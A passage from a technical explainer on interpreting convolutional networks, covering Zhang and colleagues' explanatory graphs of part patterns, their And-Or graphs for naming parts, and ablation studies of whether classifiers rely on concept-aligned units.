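where $N$ is the number of nodes for the filter and "none" is the noise component. The exponent $F(p)$ makes a strong activation count several times. The factor $1/(N+1)$ gives every node and the noise component the same weight in advance, so the model doesn't learn that some patterns are more common than others. Learning maximises the product of these fits over all filters in the layer and all training images.

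Both weak and strong activations contribute to the explanatory graph. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage over Network Dissection, which applies a threshold to activations. If a filter responds strongly to heads and weakly to legs, that threshold might remove all of its activations on the legs.

Positions with no activation have no effect, since any number to the power of zero is 1. The model is therefore not penalized for predicting a pattern where the filter has no activation. It learns where a filter's activations occur when there are some, but not how often they should occur.

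### Where each node predicts its pattern

An animal can stand or turn its head differently from one photograph to the next, so a node can't simply store a fixed position for an ear. Zhang and colleagues instead predict it from patterns in the next layer up, whose positions in the photograph are already known. Each node $V$ has links to a set $E_V$ of $M$ upper nodes. An upper node $U$, found at position $p_U$ in the current image, predicts that $V$ will be at

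$$m_{U\to V}=p_U+(\mu_V-\mu_U)$$

where $\mu_V$ and $\mu_U$ are learned reference positions. Only their difference matters. It gives the usual offset from one pattern to the other, such as "20 pixels up and 5 to the left". The researchers measure all positions on the original image, which makes layers with maps of different sizes comparable.

The pattern will rarely be exactly at the predicted position, so the model surrounds each prediction with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve with standard deviation $\sigma_U$. It combines the predictions from all the linked nodes as follows:

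$$P(p\mid V)=\gamma\prod_{U\in E_V}\mathcal N\big(p\mid m_{U\to V},\,\sigma_U^2\big)^{1/M},\qquad P(p\mid\text{none})=\gamma\tau$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the height of the Gaussian at $p$, $\gamma$ is a scaling constant that cancels out during learning, and $\tau$ sets the level of the noise component, which is the same everywhere in the image. The longer version by Zhang and colleagues uses the same equations.

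The exponent $1/M$ keeps the combined curve from becoming too narrow. Without it, 15 links that each have a standard deviation of 5 would combine into a curve with a standard deviation of 5/√15, or about 1.3. That width would be right only if the links were independent measurements, and parts of one animal tend to move together. With the exponent, the combined curve keeps a standard deviation of 5 however many links there are.

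### A one-dimensional example

Suppose positions run from 0 at the left edge of the image to 100 at the right. A filter has two nodes, A for the head and B for a leg, each linked to one upper node. In this photograph, A's upper node is at 35 and its learned offset is −5, so A's predicted position is 30. B's upper node is at 70 and its learned offset is +10, so B's predicted position is 80. Both Gaussians have a standard deviation of 5.

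The filter is active at position 33. Relative to the top of each curve, the likelihood of this activation is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(33-30)^2}{2\times5^2}\Big)=\exp(-0.18)\approx0.84$$

under A, and exp(−44.18), which is almost zero, under B. Let the noise component have a constant likelihood of 0.1 on the same scale. The model then divides the activation among the three in proportion to their likelihoods, so A receives 0.84/(0.84 + 0.1), or about 89%, and noise receives the other 11%. Other positions give different results:

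| Position of the activation | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Share of A | Share of B | Share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.84 | almost 0 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| 42 | 0.06 | almost 0 | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| 55 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 78 | almost 0 | 0.92 | 0% | 90% | 10% |

The same filter produced all four activations, and the ones at 33 and 78 don't differ in strength or appearance, so the model separates them only by position. It assigns an activation mostly to noise if the activation is more than about 10.7 from both predictions, the distance at which the Gaussian falls to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues also set $\tau$ to 0.1, but they compare it with the Gaussian's actual height, which depends on its width and on the unit of length, so the paper's cut-off distance may be quite different.

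In another photograph, the animal stands 12 units further to the right. The upper nodes are now at 47 and 82, which moves the predictions to 42 and 92. An activation at 45 has a likelihood of 0.84 under A, the same as the activation at 33 had before. If A were fixed at 30, the likelihood at 45 would be only 0.01, and the model would treat the head as noise.

A real node has several links, and their predictions can disagree. If all the Gaussians have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the product in the formula simplifies, apart from constants, to

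$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(p-\bar m)^2+s^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the predicted positions and $s^2$ is their variance. Three links that predict 28, 31 and 31 average 30, with a variance of 2, which lowers the likelihood at 30 only slightly, to 0.96. Predictions of 10, 30 and 50 also average 30, but their variance of 267 lowers the likelihood there to 0.005. This is far below the noise level of 0.1, so the model would assign even an activation at exactly 30 to noise.

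The model therefore counts an activation as a part only if the linked patterns are in a familiar arrangement. This helps remove background activations, since a patch of grass has no stable position relative to a horse's head. It could also remove a real part when the animal is in an unusual pose.

When the standard deviations differ, the centre is a weighted average, with larger weights for links with smaller deviations. Real positions have two coordinates, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

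### Learning from the top layer down

The method learns the graph from the highest selected layer down, the reverse of the order in which the network computes. Zhang and colleagues choose this order because patterns in high layers usually cover large parts of an object and are easier to tell apart. Patterns in low layers are simpler shapes, and a short curve might belong to an ear, a nostril or a hoof. Once the head has been located, the curve's position relative to it helps identify the part.

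The top layer has no layer above it in the graph, so each of its nodes has a fixed position in the cropped image:

$$P(p\mid V)\propto\mathcal N(p\mid\mu_V,\sigma_V^2)$$

Cropping makes this workable, because heads tend to appear in similar places when every picture is cropped tightly around an animal. The approach may fail if animals face different ways. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* gives the example of a filter that responds to both heads and tails. A horse facing left has its head near the upper left of the crop, while a horse facing right may have its tail near there. A top-layer node at the upper left could then combine two parts that the graph should separate, and it has no links that could correct the mistake.

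After learning the top layer, the procedure locates each of that layer's nodes in every training image. It then uses these positions to learn the next layer down, and repeats this until it reaches the lowest selected layer. It doesn't revise finished layers, so if an upper node matches the head in some images and the tail in others, the procedure can leave lower nodes unlinked to it but can't correct it.

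Within a layer, the nodes' reference positions determine which activations are assigned to each node, and those activations determine the node's best reference position. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method that starts with a guess and alternates between assigning activations and updating positions. Each node begins at a random reference position, with no links to real nodes.

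The first step divides each activation among the nodes and noise, as in the example. The second step adjusts every reference position using the activations assigned to it:

$$\mu_V\;\leftarrow\;\mu_V+\eta\sum_{\text{images}}\sum_{p}P(V\mid p)\,F(p)\,\frac{p-\bar m_V}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $P(V\mid p)$ is the node's share of the activation at $p$, $\bar m_V$ is the node's predicted position in that image, and $\eta$ controls the size of the step. The last fraction is the derivative in the researchers' update rule when all links have the same standard deviation.

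If the activation at 33 has a strength of 2, it contributes 0.89 × 2 × 3/25, or about 0.21, to A's sum. This is positive, so it moves A's reference position slightly to the right. The activation at 78 contributes almost nothing to A, because A's share of it is nearly zero.

The adjustments stop when the contributions from different images cancel. Suppose A's activations in three images lie 3, 1 and 5 units to the right of the predictions, with strengths of 2, 1 and 1, and A has the same share of each. The reference position settles after moving right by the weighted average of these distances, (2 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 5)/4 = 3.

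After updating a layer's reference positions, the procedure chooses each node's links again and returns to the first step. Zhang and colleagues repeat this cycle 20 times for each layer. EM generally improves the fit until small changes can't improve it further, but the resulting solution isn't always the best one overall. Different random starting positions could therefore give somewhat different graphs of the same network.

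### Choosing the edges

Each node below the top layer has 15 edges, and the procedure chooses them from all the nodes in the layer above. A useful upper node is one whose position predicts the lower node's activations accurately in many images. Suppose a lower filter responds to an ear in four photographs, and there are two candidate upper nodes, C and D:

| Photograph | Ear activation | Position of C | Offset from C | Position of D | Offset from D |
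|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 38 | −5 | 40 | −7 |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | −5 | 42 | +3 |
| 3 | 21 | 27 | −6 | 45 | −24 |
| 4 | 60 | 64 | −4 | 41 | +19 |

The offset from C is always close to −5, with a standard deviation of 0.7. C might be a pattern on the animal's face. The offset from D has a standard deviation of 15.6, perhaps because D responds to something near the centre of the picture that doesn't move with the head. An edge to C makes the ear activations much more likely under the model than an edge to D does, so the procedure selects the edge to C.

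Testing every combination of edges would be impossible, because the top layer of the VGG-16 graph has 10,240 nodes, which allows about 10⁴⁸ different sets of 15. Zhang and colleagues instead use a greedy strategy, which builds a set from the choices that look best at each stage. This is fast, but it can miss a set whose members work better together than separately.

The VGG-16 graph has 768,000 edges, 15 for each of the 51,200 nodes below the top layer. To keep their picture of the graph readable, Zhang and colleagues draw only 1% of the nodes and 10% of those nodes' edges.

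These edges form a hierarchy in which each lower node has 15 upper nodes and each upper node usually has many lower nodes. The graph can therefore place the same ear pattern under several overlapping patterns of the face, whereas in an anatomical diagram an ear belongs to one head and the head to one body.

### Finding the patterns in a new image

To apply the graph to a new photograph, the researchers run the photograph through the network and record the activation maps. They then locate the nodes from the top layer down, using the learned reference positions and edges without changing them. For each node, they calculate a score at every position in its filter's map:

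$$S_V(p)=F(p)\,P(p\mid V)$$

The position with the highest score becomes the node's location, which in turn helps to predict the locations of nodes in the layer below.

The score multiplies an activation's strength by the likelihood of its position. In the one-dimensional example, an activation of 2 at position 33 has a relative score of 2 × 0.84 = 1.67 for node A. An activation at 40 has a likelihood of only 0.14, so it would need a strength of more than 12 to become A's location instead. At 80, even an extremely strong activation would almost certainly not be chosen. The same map can therefore supply one location for the head and another for the leg.

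The method chooses each node's location separately, so it can assign two nodes of one filter to the same activation. This is likely if the nodes have similar reference positions. A list of active nodes can therefore include a single response more than once.

The calculation returns the best available location even when the part isn't visible. If a fence hides the horse's leg, node B might select a weak activation on the fence, and only the low score would indicate that the part is missing. Zhang and colleagues say that the graph shows whether a pattern is present, but deciding this from a score requires a cut-off. They kept the top half of the patterns for their heat maps and the top 10% when they reconstructed images from the active patterns. In the VGG-16 graph, 10% of all nodes would be about 6,100.

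### What a node stands for

A node combines a filter with a typical position relative to other patterns. The filter determines what kind of appearance can activate the node, and the position determines which of the filter's activations belong to the node. The model doesn't compare the appearance of activations from the same filter, so if a filter responds to both eyes and dark spots, and a spot often appears where the model predicts an eye, the node will include both.

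The model can also mistake a texture for several parts. A filter that responds to fur may be active over a horse's whole body, and the fur on the shoulder has a fairly stable position relative to the head. The model could then assign separate nodes to the fur on the shoulder, back and hip. Each node would have a consistent location, although the filter detects the same texture at all of them. The noise component can remove scattered activations, but it would probably not remove a texture that always covers the same parts of an animal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that textures remain difficult to separate.

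Position also can't separate two concepts that appear in the same place, such as a horse's face and a cow's face in a network trained on both. Formulas and natural-language descriptions can list both animals but usually don't specify where on the body the response occurs.

Nodes have no names, so a person has to look at the image regions a node selects and decide whether they show an ear, part of an ear or something without a common name. Zhang and colleagues later used a few labelled examples to attach names such as "head" to groups of nodes, but the graph is complete without this step.

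### What an edge stands for

An edge from a lower node to an upper node means that their patterns tend to keep the same offset from image to image. Zhang and colleagues say it represents both the patterns' spatial relationship and their co-activation, or tendency to be active together. The model represents the spatial relationship explicitly by storing an offset and a standard deviation. It represents co-activation only indirectly, because the formula uses the upper node's location but not its score.

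Suppose an upper node represents a horn, and half of the animals in the training images have no horns. The model still assigns the node a location in every image, and that location affects the predictions for any lower nodes linked to it. In images without horns, the location is likely to be erratic. This makes the offset less stable, so the procedure will probably choose other edges. The chosen edges therefore tend to connect patterns that occur together, although the model never measures how often they do.

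The relationship is also one-sided. If an ear pattern has an edge to a face pattern, the ear pattern tends to activate at a steady offset from the face. But a face may appear without an active ear pattern, because the model has no penalty for a lower filter that doesn't activate.

An edge may link a component to the larger pattern that contains it, but it doesn't have to. An ear and a muzzle also have a stable arrangement, although neither is part of the other. The most stable offset may be between two filters in different layers that respond to the same ear, since their positions would nearly coincide. An edge between them would connect two detectors of one part, and a chain of such edges could look like a hierarchy without combining small parts into larger ones.

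The learning procedure fits edges to activations, so the network's weights affect the graph only through the activations they produce. Two networks with different weights can have identical activations. Suppose two filters in a lower layer always produce the same map, and a filter in the next layer uses only one of them. Moving the higher filter's weights to the duplicate changes which filter it uses but leaves every activation unchanged. Given the same random start, the procedure would learn the same graph for both networks.

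An edge can connect patterns that have no direct connection in the network. In the ninth and tenth layers of VGG-16, neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart for an image 224 pixels wide. The tenth layer's kernels are 3 × 3, so each of its values depends only on the 3 × 3 block of ninth-layer positions around it. The graph's rule for choosing edges has no such limit, so it could link an ear in the ninth layer to a muzzle 40 pixels away in the tenth, although the activation at the muzzle doesn't depend on the activation at the ear. The edges between the tenth and twelfth layers skip the eleventh, so no single weight could correspond to any of them.

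This design is reasonable for describing how patterns are arranged on an animal, which requires only their positions. Showing how the network builds one pattern from another requires a different kind of edge. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) assembles strongly connected neurons into a circuit for the visual concept in a given query. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) builds a graph between layers of a vision model, where each edge estimates how much a concept in an earlier layer contributes to one in a later layer. An ear and a muzzle that always appear together would have a strong edge in this graph only if the method found that one contributed to the other.

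## Do the graph's nodes correspond to object parts?

Researchers choose how many nodes an explanatory graph has, so having thousands of them is not evidence that they correspond to real parts. To test whether they do, Zhang and colleagues asked people whether a node matched the same part in different photographs, measured how much its position varied relative to marked landmarks, and used groups of nodes to find animals' heads.

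The researchers built graphs for three classifiers (VGG-16 and two residual networks, with 50 and 152 layers) and for the encoder of a VAE-GAN. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers from which another network can redraw it.

The photographs covered 37 animal categories. Thirty came from ImageNet's 2013 detection challenge and six from the VOC Part dataset. The researchers treated CUB200-2011, a collection of 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, as the remaining category. They chose animals because animals' bodies bend, which makes their parts harder to locate than those of rigid objects.

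### Do people see the same part each time?

For the first test, the researchers used networks trained on the bird photographs and took nodes from the second layer of each graph. For each node, they ranked the images by the node's score and kept the top images that together made up about 30% of its total score. Raters then counted how many of the selected regions showed the same part. If eight out of ten regions show a beak and two show a leg, the node's purity is 80%.

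Raters did the same for ordinary filters, using either a filter's whole activation map or only its highest peak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the nodes represented explicit parts, while the filters mixed several parts.

In VGG-16, the second graph layer has 20,480 nodes for 512 filters. To compare equal numbers, the researchers also averaged purity over only the 512 nodes with the highest total scores. This favours the graph, because it compares the top 2.5% of the nodes with all of the filters. The result is good evidence that the graph contains many consistent nodes, but weaker evidence that a typical node is consistent. The 30% rule also leaves out each node's weaker responses, where errors are most likely.

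To check what the nodes capture, Zhang and colleagues also set every activation to zero except those assigned to the highest-scoring 10% of nodes, then had a second network reconstruct the photograph from what remained. The reconstructions preserved the animal's general appearance but lost the background and small details. Most of the high-scoring nodes therefore seem to lie on the animal, though this doesn't show that each one marks a particular part.

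### Location instability

The second test needs no raters. If a node always marks a bird's wing, its distance from the bird's head should be similar in every photograph. People had already marked the head, back and tail in the test images, so the researchers could measure the node's distance from each landmark and divide it by the image's diagonal. They defined the node's location instability as

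$$\frac{1}{3}\big(\sigma_{\text{head}}+\sigma_{\text{back}}+\sigma_{\text{tail}}\big)$$

where $\sigma_{\text{head}}$ is the standard deviation, across images, of the distance to the head, and likewise for the other two.

If a node's distances from the head in four images are 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20, their standard deviation is 0.014. A filter whose highest peak alternates between the head and the tail might have distances of 0.05, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

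For each network, Zhang and colleagues took the 500 highest-scoring nodes and the 500 filters with the strongest activations, and measured each on its top 20 images:

| Network | Highest peak of a filter | Graph node | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.133 | 0.085 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.135 | 0.086 | 36% |
| VGG-16 | 0.140 | 0.064 | 54% |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.194 | 0.107 | 45% |

On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the figures for VGG-16 correspond to about 44 pixels for a filter and 20 for a node. Two older methods also did worse than the nodes. A method that finds distinctive image patches scored 0.134, about the same as the classifiers' filters, and one that selects filters as part detectors scored 0.229.

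The improvement is large and appears in all four networks, but some of it follows from how the graph works. A filter's highest peak can be anywhere in the image, while a node favours activations near the position predicted from other patterns. This would reduce location instability even if the filter responded to nothing in particular, as long as the other patterns followed the animal. Even a rule that always chose the same point in the image might do fairly well, because the images are cropped so that the birds line up. Comparing the nodes with such a rule, or with a graph of an untrained network, would show how much of the stability comes from what the network has learned, but Zhang and colleagues made neither comparison.

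Selection also matters here because 500 nodes are less than 1% of the graph for VGG-16, while 500 filters are about 12% of the filters in its convolutional layers.

A stable location also doesn't show what the node responds to, since a node for a patch of fur could score well too. The location is only the centre of the region that can affect the activation. The formula for receptive fields gives this region a width of 92 pixels for the second graph layer of VGG-16 and 196 for the top one, in an image 224 pixels wide. The region that strongly affects the activation is usually smaller, but a node centred on a bird's eye could still depend on the outline of its whole head.

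*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) avoids this problem in a different kind of part graph, built for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Its method computes each node only from the pixels of one part, so nothing outside that part can affect the node. It represents interactions between parts only in the edges, and computes each edge from a single pair of parts.

Location instability can also give an accurate node a poor score. If a bird turns to preen its back, a node that follows the beak perfectly will move closer to the tail. Scores from different studies are not directly comparable, because they depend on the choice of landmarks. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), from the same research group, uses the head and front legs for the ImageNet animals and the head, neck and torso for those in VOC Part.

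### Attaching names with an And-Or graph

Even a perfectly consistent node has no name. Zhang and colleagues had developed a way to supply one in 2016, before they introduced the explanatory graph. They wanted to teach a network a new part from very few examples, as someone might need to do when showing a robot how to grasp a cup by its handle. Their solution was an And-Or graph, in which an AND node combines several components and an OR node chooses among alternatives. For a sheep's head, it has four levels:

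| Level | Type of node | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named part | OR | Sheep's head |
| Template | AND | A black head seen from the front |
| Pattern | OR | A corner of the nose |
| Activation | End point | One position in a filter's map |

The named part is an OR node because a head can match any of several templates, such as a black head from the front or a white head from the side. A template is an AND node because it combines evidence from many patterns. Each pattern is also an OR node because it can appear at any of several positions.

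In the version for the explanatory graph, the patterns are the graph's nodes. A person draws a box around the head in three photographs, one for each template. The method locates all the nodes in each of these photographs and ranks them by

$$S_V\,\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert p_V-p^*\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $S_V$ is the node's score, $p_V$ its location, $p^*$ the centre of the box, and $\sigma$ 30% of the image's width. It attaches the highest-ranked nodes to the template and stores each one's offset from the centre of the head.

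In a new photograph, each attached node predicts where the head is, and the template averages the predictions. Suppose positions run along a line, and the labelled head is at 40. Three nodes at 30, 52 and 35 get the offsets +10, −12 and +5. If the same nodes appear at 50, 71 and 54 in a new photograph, they predict 60, 59 and 59, so the template places the head at about 59. The method does this for all three templates and keeps the position given by the template whose nodes have the highest total score.

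The label "head" describes the group of nodes better than it describes any one of them. In an image 224 pixels wide, $\sigma$ is 67 pixels, and a node that far from the centre of the head keeps 61% of its score in the ranking. The group can therefore include nodes on the neck or shoulder, which may be useful because the position of the neck is good evidence of where the head is. Zhang and colleagues attached 10% of all nodes (about 6,100 for VGG-16) to each template for the ImageNet animals and the birds, and 40% (about 24,600) for the VOC animals. The larger groups contain so many nodes that many of them must lie on other parts of the animal.

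This limits how much of the hierarchy a person can read. The top two levels make sense to a reader, but people defined them. Each template has thousands of unnamed patterns below it. The 2016 version had the same problem, with an average of 4,576 patterns per template and 136 possible positions per pattern. By contrast, a six-part graph in *Keeping Parts Honest* has at most 15 edges.

The And-Or graph is also a separate hierarchy from the explanatory graph's. The explanatory graph's edges help locate the nodes, but the And-Or graph doesn't use those edges to decide which patterns make up a head. Accuracy in finding heads therefore tests the edges only indirectly.

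In *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering* (2017), a later paper by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, the program identifies objects that the current And-Or graph can't explain and asks a person about only those. It then uses the answers to find the missing patterns. This method located parts at least as well as versions of Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector, with about a sixth to a third as many part labels. *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering* (2018) develops the same approach.

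### Finding heads from three examples

The third test measured how well the And-Or graph located heads in new photographs. All methods received the same three labelled heads for each category. The table gives the average normalised distance between the predicted and true positions (lower is better) and the share of heads whose predicted box overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Method | Distance, birds | Distance, VOC | Distance, ImageNet | Heads found, VOC | Heads found, ImageNet |
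|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | 0.086 | 0.177 | 0.125 | 20.3% | 39.1% |
| Linear classifier on VGG-16 features | 0.312 | 0.244 | 0.184 | 12.6% | 25.7% |
| Fast R-CNN, first trained on whole animals | 0.413 | 0.303 | 0.246 | 15.5% | 31.9% |
| Part model without deep features (SS-DPM) | 0.347 | 0.280 | 0.242 | 1.5% | 7.0% |

Zhang and colleagues compared the explanatory graph with several other methods, and it had the best average in every column. Measured by distance, it came first for 24 of the 30 ImageNet animals and five of the six VOC animals.

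The overlap results are less consistent. At least one other method found more heads than the graph for 12 of the 30 ImageNet animals and three of the six VOC animals. For cows, the graph found 8.2% of heads and Fast R-CNN found 18.7%. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method predicts only the centre of a head, not its size, which is a disadvantage on this measure. They say detectors did better in "very few cases", but Fast R-CNN found more heads for ten of the 30 ImageNet animals.

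Three examples are also very few for training a detector. In the 2016 experiments, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of labelled heads to 12, and most of the And-Or graph's lead disappeared:

| Heads found | VOC, 3 labels | VOC, 12 labels | ImageNet, 3 labels | ImageNet, 12 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 And-Or graph | 29.2% | 34.6% | 40.1% | 55.0% |
| Fast R-CNN | 15.5% | 31.3% | 31.9% | 53.6% |

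The researchers tested the explanatory graph with only three labels. Its advantage over detectors may well shrink in the same way with more labels.

The 2016 And-Or graph is a more informative comparison than Fast R-CNN, because it also used VGG-16 and combined thousands of patterns. The main difference is that the And-Or graph used part labels to choose its patterns, while the explanatory graph found its patterns without them. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the explanatory graph had slightly smaller distances: 0.125 against 0.134 for the ImageNet animals, 0.086 against 0.092 for the birds, and 0.1765 against 0.1767 for the VOC animals. They conclude that the explanatory graph outperforms learning from part labels. By overlap, however, the 2016 results are better, with 29.2% of VOC heads located against 20.3%, and 40.1% of ImageNet heads against 39.1%.

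The two methods seem about equally good at locating heads. That is still an achievement for the explanatory graph, since it means that useful patterns can be found without part labels. But it also suggests that most of the lead over the detectors comes from what the two methods share, which is VGG-16's features and the averaging of many predictions.

Averaging also makes this a weak test of individual nodes. If 100 nodes each predict the head's position along one axis with an independent error of 40 pixels, their average has an error of 4 pixels. Real errors are not independent, so averaging helps less, but a group can still locate the head accurately when most of its nodes cannot.

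The test covers only heads, which are probably among the easier parts. In 2016, with three labels, the And-Or graph placed the predicted centre inside the true box for 83.2% of heads but 71.2% of front legs in the ImageNet animals. The crops were also supposed to contain the part, so the test can't show whether the method would report a head in a picture without one.

### Beyond one animal at a time

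All of these measurements come from networks trained on a single category, using images cropped to the animal. The researchers are right that bending bodies are a difficult case, but animals of one kind also share a body plan, so their parts keep roughly the same arrangement, and the graph depends on this. None of the 37 categories tests the graph on scenes that lack such an arrangement, such as a bedroom, where the lamp can be on either side of the bed or across the room.

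Results vary widely even among animals. The explanatory graph found 67.3% of giant pandas' heads but only 3.5% of lobsters' heads, and none of the other methods did better on lobsters.

The researchers later trained a somewhat broader network, a VGG-16 that separates six kinds of animal from fourteen other categories. They illustrated its graph with image patches, in which a node usually marked a part that several of the animals share. This is encouraging, but the six animals were a bird and five four-legged mammals, and the patches don't show how often nodes fail to mark a part.

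*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that part nodes would describe a general classifier equally well. It uses a different method to find concepts and link them across layers, and reports that the later layers of convolutional networks tend towards concepts that cover the entire foreground or background. In one example, a late concept for birds combines earlier concepts for branches, background and a bird's head. A graph learned from tightly cropped images of birds would probably miss much of what the branches and background contribute.

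No independent group appears to have repeated the explanatory graph experiments, and no one appears to have extended the method to vision transformers. *Schema Inference for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) cites explanatory graphs as earlier work on convolutional networks, but develops its own method for transformers because their attention mechanism explicitly represents how parts of an image interact. The evidence that the explanatory graph method works on more than one architecture therefore comes from the original researchers' tests on VGG-16, the two residual networks and the VAE-GAN encoder.

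## Does the network use the labelled units and the links between parts?

Network Dissection can show that a unit is active wherever a photograph contains a bed, but the classifier may not use that unit. Later layers may give it almost no weight, or get the same information from other units. A unit's overlap with a concept and the steady position of a part pattern are both only correlations between activations and image content. To find out whether the output depends on a unit, researchers have to change the unit and see whether the output changes.

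The usual way to test whether a network uses a labelled unit is ablation. Researchers set the unit's output to zero for every image, leave the rest of the network as it is, and measure how far accuracy falls. A large drop shows that the trained network relies on the unit, but a small drop is harder to interpret. Suppose a network classifies an image as a bedroom whenever its evidence for a bed exceeds 2, and two units each contribute 3. Removing either unit leaves 3, so the classification stays the same. Removing both changes it, but testing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters.

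### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that treats all classes alike scores 0, and one that is active for a single class scores 1.

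Morcos and colleagues removed units from three networks and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

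Class selectivity isn't the same as matching a concept, so that conclusion doesn't necessarily undermine Network Dissection. A perfect lamp detector would be active for bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms, so its class selectivity could be low. Morcos and colleagues say they did not measure selectivity for features. Their convolutional networks also used batch normalisation, which they found makes units less selective. Bau and colleagues similarly found that it reduces the number of concept detectors. Above all, Morcos and colleagues measured damage over all classes together.

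### Damage to a single class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test and also measured the loss of accuracy for each class. They removed a unit that responds to beds from the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

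Both results are correct, because overall accuracy is an average over classes. If $\Delta_k$ is the drop for class $k$ and every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{365}\sum_{k=1}^{365}\Delta_k$$

The 23-point drop for youth hostels therefore adds only 23/365, or 0.06 points, to the overall drop. Even if removing a unit took one class from 100% accuracy to zero, overall accuracy would fall by just 0.27 points if other classes were unaffected.

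Removing other units had effects similar to removing the bed unit. Without a unit for waterfalls, accuracy on waterfall scenes fell by 50 points. Removing any one of more than half the units in the fifth layer lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class, but no single removal changed overall accuracy by as much as one point.

Almost any change will look harmful if it is judged by the worst of 365 classes, since a few classes will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer at random, as Bau and colleagues had done, and removed single axes of the rotated layer instead of units. Removing an axis generally did less harm to the worst-hit class than removing a unit, so chance alone can't explain the results.

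Removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, in line with Morcos and colleagues, but more damage to the worst-hit class. The damage to that class was also related to a unit's highest IoU with any concept, though less strongly than to selectivity. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units aligned with a concept spread their contribution over many classes.

They then tested whether concept scores can predict which class a unit matters to. Using fifth-layer units from three AlexNets, they trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with every concept, which scene's classification would worsen most if the unit were removed. On units from two other AlexNets, the prediction was right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 scenes. Class selectivity did about as well, at 38.1%. This is some of the best evidence that Network Dissection's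 measurements are informative about a unit's role. However, the classifier used all of a unit's scores, and a single label contains much less information.

Training affects how much a network depends on any one unit. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet while randomly switching off half of its fifth-layer units at each step. Removing a single unit from that layer then did much less damage to accuracy on any class, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable units there. Single units in the fourth layer became more important. The network was only two percentage points less accurate, so a network can classify scenes nearly as well without concentrating concepts in single units of its last convolutional layer.

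### Removing groups of units

Most classes depend on more than one unit. In the AlexNet for scenes, removing the five units most important to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

Bau and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment in 2020, on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene categories. For each class, they ranked the units by how much damage each did when removed alone. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing groups on separate images, so the ranking couldn't benefit from quirks of the test set. These are the results for ski resorts:

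| Units kept | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Removing 4% of the layer's units left the network barely able to recognise ski resorts but lowered its overall accuracy by less than one point. The pattern was similar across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy on the class by an average of 3.6 points.

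The result for keeping only 20 units is less impressive than it looks. The test is balanced, so ski resorts count for half of the score although they are only one of 365 classes. A network that recognised 95% of ski resorts but mistook 40% of other scenes for ski resorts would score 77.5%. Given one picture from each class, it would wrongly label about 146 of them as ski resorts. The 20 units therefore carry most of the evidence for a ski resort, but the network may need many other units to rule out different scenes.

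The ranking didn't use concept labels, so the labels of the top units are informative. The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Units among the top four for many classes also tended to match concepts better than units that were important for only one class or none. This helps explain the findings of Morcos and colleagues, because a snow unit can be important for several classes without being selective for any of them.

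Bau and colleagues found further support in adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly to make a network misclassify it. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those they had identified through ablation as important to the original class or the false one.

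*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none. But a unit may seem useless only because it has duplicates. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point about earlier studies, including one in which selectivity seemed beneficial only when researchers removed many units together.

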